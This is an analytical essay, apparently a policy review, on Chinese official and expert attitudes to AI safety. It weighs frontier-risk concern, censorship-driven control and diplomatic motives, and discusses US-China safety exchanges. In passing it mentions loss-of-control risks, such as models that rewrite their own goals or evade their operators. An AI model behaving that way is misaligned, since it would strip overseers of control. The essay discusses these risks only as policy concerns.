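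Even the experts in the *Global Times* fit this description fairly well. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University objected to the proposal's source, pointing out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, doubted that the proposal was feasible and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Someone who holds either view might accept a different proposal, perhaps one that applied equally to both countries and left out the export controls. But the newspaper chose its experts, and a handful of quotations can't show how many people in China think this way.

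The public evidence shows that officials were mostly attacking the essay's treatment of China. The more interesting claim, that some influential people are open to pacing, depends on private conversations, so readers have to trust the authors on who these people are, how influential they are and exactly what they said.

### Asking people in China

Sheehan has also tried to make such conversations more systematic. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, he asked about a dozen Chinese AI policy experts to rank risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. These experts inform government regulation and company policy. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven in 2024 and second in 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks.

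Catastrophic risk was also on the list, and in early 2026 it ranked well behind jobs and misinformation. Outsiders should therefore be careful not to assume that Chinese experts who talk about AI risk mean the same dangers as researchers in California. The experts may still have taken catastrophe seriously, because a ranking measures only relative concern. The survey also came before the summer's arguments about pacing and the *Qiushi* article.

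Sheehan himself calls the surveys "very unscientific". He warns of selection bias and says the rankings may not reflect deeply held beliefs. With only a dozen participants, replacing a few of them could also move a risk several places in the rankings.

The result on jobs is more convincing than the sample size suggests because public documents, which anyone who reads Chinese can check, changed in the same direction. The first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, described AI in neutral terms as "transforming traditional views on employment". The second version, a year later, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment, and in March the new Five-Year Plan included a passage on the subject.

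Insiders' accounts of the cause are harder to check. Several influential people independently told Sheehan that officials had started to worry about jobs after a public outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan in 2024. He was fairly confident of this because the accounts agreed. One person also said that taxi drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan could find no trace of this online, but a failed search proves much less in a country with heavy censorship than it would elsewhere. He didn't know whether the story was a rumour or whether censors had removed the evidence.

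An analyst's contacts aren't a random sample. Chinese experts who regularly talk to foreign researchers are probably more interested in international cooperation than their colleagues, and they may know what their visitors hope to hear. Anonymity protects them, but it prevents other researchers from asking them the same questions. Sheehan's statement that influential people are interested in pacing could be accurate and still describe a small minority.

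Selina Xu, a technology analyst interviewed alongside Sheehan, said it is hard to know exactly what China's top leaders think, so she also looks at policy and industry. She noted that the "AI Plus" plan, the national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans. American export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and Sheehan argued that a government secretly collecting them for one giant project would be unlikely to tell local officials everywhere to use AI in factories and hospitals. He saw the push for widespread use as a strong sign of the government's priorities, though he couldn't rule out a hidden store of chips in a bunker in western China.

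## Concern or strategy: the competing readings

Analysts mostly agree on what Chinese officials have said about AI safety but disagree about why they said it. Some think the leadership is increasingly worried about frontier AI, while others think it mainly wants political control or diplomatic advantage. Others think the answer depends on which Chinese institution is speaking. Most analysts hold more than one of these views.

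### Growing concern about frontier risk

Sheehan based his 2024 argument largely on who in China was warning about catastrophe and how close those people were to the government. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, probably China's most respected computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's AI ethics committee, co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to "large-scale loss of life" and even human extinction, and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Yao and other Chinese scientists met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement recommending red lines for AI developers. The head of the Chinese startup Zhipu AI also signed it, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments made at an international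 summit in Seoul.

Sheehan argued that such warnings matter more in China than in America, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders have less say in public debate. Official texts later used similar language, including Xi's 2023 principle on human control and the Third Plenum clause. This sequence is consistent with his account, but also with the government having borrowed its scientists' vocabulary for other purposes.

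Scott Singer found comparable evidence among companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a safety pledge that proposed a system for testing models during development. The China Media Project quotes Singer as seeing "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and America.

The regulator's own documents are harder to dismiss. The CAC supervises TC260, the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, and loss of control appears in every version of the framework. The 2024 version mentioned it briefly, Sheehan and Singer found more concern about it in the 2025 version, and Channing Lee of SCSP reports that the September 2026 version recognises both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Its inclusion in three versions in three years suggests that someone with influence over the text keeps wanting it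 there, whereas a single mention could have been merely rhetorical.

But the framework is only guidance. In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group similarly described China's requirements for foundation models (the general-purpose models on which most applications are built) as modest. She thought officials had paid little attention to the dangers of such models while Chinese models lagged, and had become more interested as Chinese models approached the frontier. She also gave a less flattering reason for the change, that a country seeking global leadership has to engage with other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

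Sheehan has since described the leadership's concern as less settled than that of Western safety researchers. In interviews published in Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), he said Americans fit every incident into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), while China's leaders assess new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If he is right, their concern could fade, or grow quickly after a serious accident.

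### Political control

Alex Colville replied directly to Sheehan and Singer in a 2025 article for the China Media Project. He thought they had mistaken shared vocabulary for shared aims. The English version of the company pledge promises "AI safety and security". To find out what Chinese companies would understand by that phrase, Colville turned to standards the CAC released in March 2025.

The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks". The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", the Party's official creed, such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must write at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content their service supports, and update them at least once a month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a key body in the drafting process, shows what the regulators might have in mind. Some test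 whether a model treats advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Contributors to the standards included ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge and two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concluded that the standards were probably a fair guide to what the companies meant by safety.

The overlap doesn't prove that much, because a company can sincerely promise to test for catastrophic risks and also help write the censorship rules it will have to follow anyway. Colville has a stronger case that the censorship rules, not the safety promises, have legal force, since no company can legally launch a model in China without filing it with the CAC and meeting its standards. Lee makes the same point from the companies' side, writing that their most immediate worry is usually a regulatory violation involving politically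 sensitive content, which could lose them future business.

Colville also tested chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek by asking them in English to recommend exchange programmes for Uyghur cultural preservation, which the sample questions treat as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and said that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's model recommended some but added praise for official efforts. When he asked Zhipu's model about democratisation in Taiwan, it replied that no such process existed.

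A few prompts can show that political restrictions affect answers in English and that models differ, but not how often this happens, since a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Colville also reported no comparison with American models. Most importantly, a censored answer about Xinjiang isn't evidence of whether the same company tests whether its model would help someone build biological weapons.

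Larger studies support Colville on censorship. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites several that found refusals, evasions or official narratives on subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Three European assessments also found distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This evidence does not contradict Sheehan's reading of the Third Plenum clause, because Colville has shown what China currently enforces under the name of AI safety, while Sheehan was writing about what its leaders had started to worry about.

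Lee broadens the political reading. She argues that Americans debate safety versus speed, or how fast models should advance relative to people's ability to test and secure them, while China mainly debates control versus speed. The Party wants companies, hospitals and local governments to adopt AI quickly, but fears that this will weaken its command over information and social order.

Her best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in a CAC-affiliated magazine. Chen listed six risks and put political security first. More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June. Chen warned that hostile forces could cheaply mass-produce rumours and fake videos to stir up conflict, and Lee notes his warning that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could cause unrest. Chen's remedies were stronger Party leadership,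 tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. He didn't propose slowing AI development. In Cowhig's translation, innovation is "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

English-language coverage emphasised different parts of the essay. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) highlighted the threat to the political regime. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) put Chen's proposed system in the headline and the problem of outdated laws just below it.

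The rest of Chen's list complicates Lee's argument. Chen listed cyberattacks second, and named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI could now find software vulnerabilities in bulk and carry out complex hacking tasks. That is a frontier AI risk by most definitions, but it concerns misuse by people, and none of his six headings is about loss of control over AI. A security minister could be expected to put political threats and foreign hackers first, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's priorities than of the whole government's.

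Chinese officials do not always put control first. When the CAC finished its generative AI rules in July 2023, it applied the information controls only to services whose output the general public could see, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor-in-chief, told the newspaper that Chinese officials have to consider whether enforcement could undermine "entrepreneurship and business vitality". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle that began in 2017, in which the balance between control and growth changes with China's view of its technological position and its economy. Unlike Lee's account, theirs explains why the same officials are strict in some years and relaxed in others.

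### Diplomatic advantage

China's decision to sign the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 is the classic case for the diplomatic reading. China sent a vice-minister of science to the British summit and joined 28 other parties, including the United States, in a statement about frontier AI risks. Even Sheehan, the best-known proponent of the view that China's concern is growing, doubted that signing proved much. The declaration imposed no new requirements, and Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut them out of international rule-making. Signing helped China stay involved whether or not its leaders shared the concerns in the text.

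China hasn't signed every agreement, however. Wang sees a gap between its rhetoric and practice, pointing out that in September 2024 it stayed out of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is about human rights and democracy, and refused to endorse a blueprint for military AI in Seoul. The refusals also suggest that including China in the talks isn't enough on its own to get its signature, and that it chooses texts that require few concessions from it. The same could be said of America, which joined China in declining a later declaration on military AI in early 2026.

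Analysts have made the same argument in more detail about CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. DigiChina noted in February 2025 that the international network of AI safety institutes had started without China, and saw the new body as a way for the country to join. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) published the fullest study of CnAISDA four months later, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. After dozens of interviews, they concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't appear set up to test models itself. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University.

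Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* names Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, the state-affiliated research academy, as evaluators of AI risk, but describes CnAISDA's own resources as limited. Singer and colleagues add that members test for risks ranging from outputs that might harm China's image to whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. Whether CnAISDA "does safety work" depends on whether its members' work counts as its own. Members were doing much of that work before the association existed, so it is weak evidence that the association has added anything beyond a shared name and more visibility.

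Singer and colleagues thought the government's support came mainly from a wish to join global discussions, but the experts it promoted seemed to them sincerely worried about catastrophe. They also found that China's presence at Bletchley had helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject at home. So even if leaders signed the declaration there for purely diplomatic reasons, they strengthened the case of scientists who wanted safety rules.

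China's approach to developing countries has more to do with influence and markets. In July 2026 Xi presented the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to the Oman Observer. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called it an attempt to compete with America over AI governance and get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She wanted to see a broader range of members before concluding that it was working. An interviewer for Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, told Xue Lan that 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, had responded to China's initiative. The interviewer suggested that their first concern might simply be access to AI.

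Some Chinese scholars are blunt about the commercial side. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS introduced the English translation. Di speaks for himself, so his essay shows that the idea is being discussed, not that the government has adopted it.

Arcesati's own analysis is more cautious. In the July 2026 forum, she discussed reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source models. She wrote that such restrictions could reflect either concern about AI systems whose goals differ from people's or fear of leaking valuable technology. She suggested watching whether Xi's speech led to more technical safety research or to tighter control of the industry. This test is useful because a government interested only in its image would have little reason to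 pay for the research.

The desire for relief from American chip controls is the hardest of these motives to prove. Chen's fourth risk was that certain countries use trade blacklists and technology restrictions to hold others back in the name of national security. The November *Qiushi* article made a similar complaint. Both treat export controls as part of the AI governance problem, which would fit a government hoping to trade safety promises for chips, but a complaint isn't an offer to trade. Officials could also want the controls lifted and still fear AI.

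### Different institutions, different motives

The career of Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, shows why many analysts avoid a single explanation. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly could far surpass human intelligence, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic." Sheehan considered the paper an important early sign of concern because Gao advised the government and had led the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI. By July 2024, however, Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility.

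Gao seemed to have changed sides when he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "Development is paramount." The South China Morning Post reported the remark the next day. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that China shouldn't restrict development "simply because of one concern or another".

Gao's full position is closer to the 2021 paper than the slogan suggests. According to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which also draws on the Post's report, Gao wanted any restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. He had warned about very similar systems five years earlier, but he rejected slowing the whole field because of them. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, identified the weak point in this approach when he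 cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits.

The "Chinese leaders" in the headline were also scientists and policy advisers, with no power to set national policy. They didn't all give the same reasons. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but also called for mandatory reporting of AI incidents.

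Companies have their own reasons for wanting to move fast. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei argued in September 2026 that Chinese laboratories couldn't yet see the risks that American ones were reporting, and should therefore build faster. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. A company that expects others to solve the problem can take the danger seriously and still spend very little on it.

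Lee has tried to match these differences to parts of the government. She puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the economic planning and industry ministries on the side of speed. A smaller community concerned with frontier risk includes the science ministry, Shanghai AI Lab and some academics, but it appears to have much less authority. She found little in the military's public doctrine to suggest that anyone there favours restraint.

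Lee admits that her map is imperfect. The industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC oversees both the content controls and the framework that discusses loss of control, so even a single regulator can have more than one motive. All these bodies also answer to the same Party leadership, which can overrule any of them. The claim that motives are mixed can explain almost any statement after the fact, so it is useful only when an analyst uses it to predict what a particular institution will do. For example, an analyst might predict that the CAC will keep enforcing its content rules while leaving loss of control in guidance documents. A binding CAC test for loss of control would count against that prediction.

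### Exchange without trust

American officials still have to decide whether to talk to China's leaders, even if nobody can settle what those leaders really believe. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that they should, and that they can benefit without trusting China. Under his proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks from its own systems out of self-interest, whatever the other did. The two would also exchange information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now.

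Sheehan's argument depends on officials being able to learn from people they don't believe. Americans can't rely on Chinese officials' statements that they take a risk "very seriously", but by asking detailed questions about testing, they can often learn whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Sheehan expects that without such contact, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety, which gives both a reason to race.

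He would share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, because some knowledge about testing a dangerous ability can help people build it. He would also refuse to bargain over chip controls, because he thinks a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly. He says America should walk away if a bargain is all China wants.

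This answers part of Colville's objection. The Party's censorship doesn't stop an engineer from explaining how to test whether a model evades its operators, and a government preoccupied with control has its own reasons to prevent AI from escaping it. But the two sides would have to establish early on which kind of *anquan* they were discussing, because a Chinese official could describe an impressive testing system that mostly checks for political content.

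CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, raises a more basic problem by arguing that the Party treats advanced AI as a tool of political control and great-power competition. If that is right, China could use safer, more reliable models for surveillance or military work, and Sheehan's 25-to-2 calculation would leave out part of the downside. The calculation would also be very hard to do, since there is no agreed way to measure either number.

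In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". Chinese participants in the talks may therefore be unable to criticise their government's safeguards, and the public can't easily press it to keep its promises. Sheehan's method is also better at detecting ignorance than a lack of influence. A well-informed expert from CnAISDA might answer every technical question convincingly yet have no influence over the ministries that decide what companies must do. Sheehan accepts that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action, and would combine the talks with a separate analysis of China's interests.

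Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that Chinese and American experts have continued unofficial talks on loss of control, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks, and have worked on clarifying their terms. The two governments announced an official AI dialogue and an incident-reporting system in September 2026, but Kanchwala describes the status of both as unclear. The American treasury secretary and China's vice-premier do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the Shenzhen summit in November.
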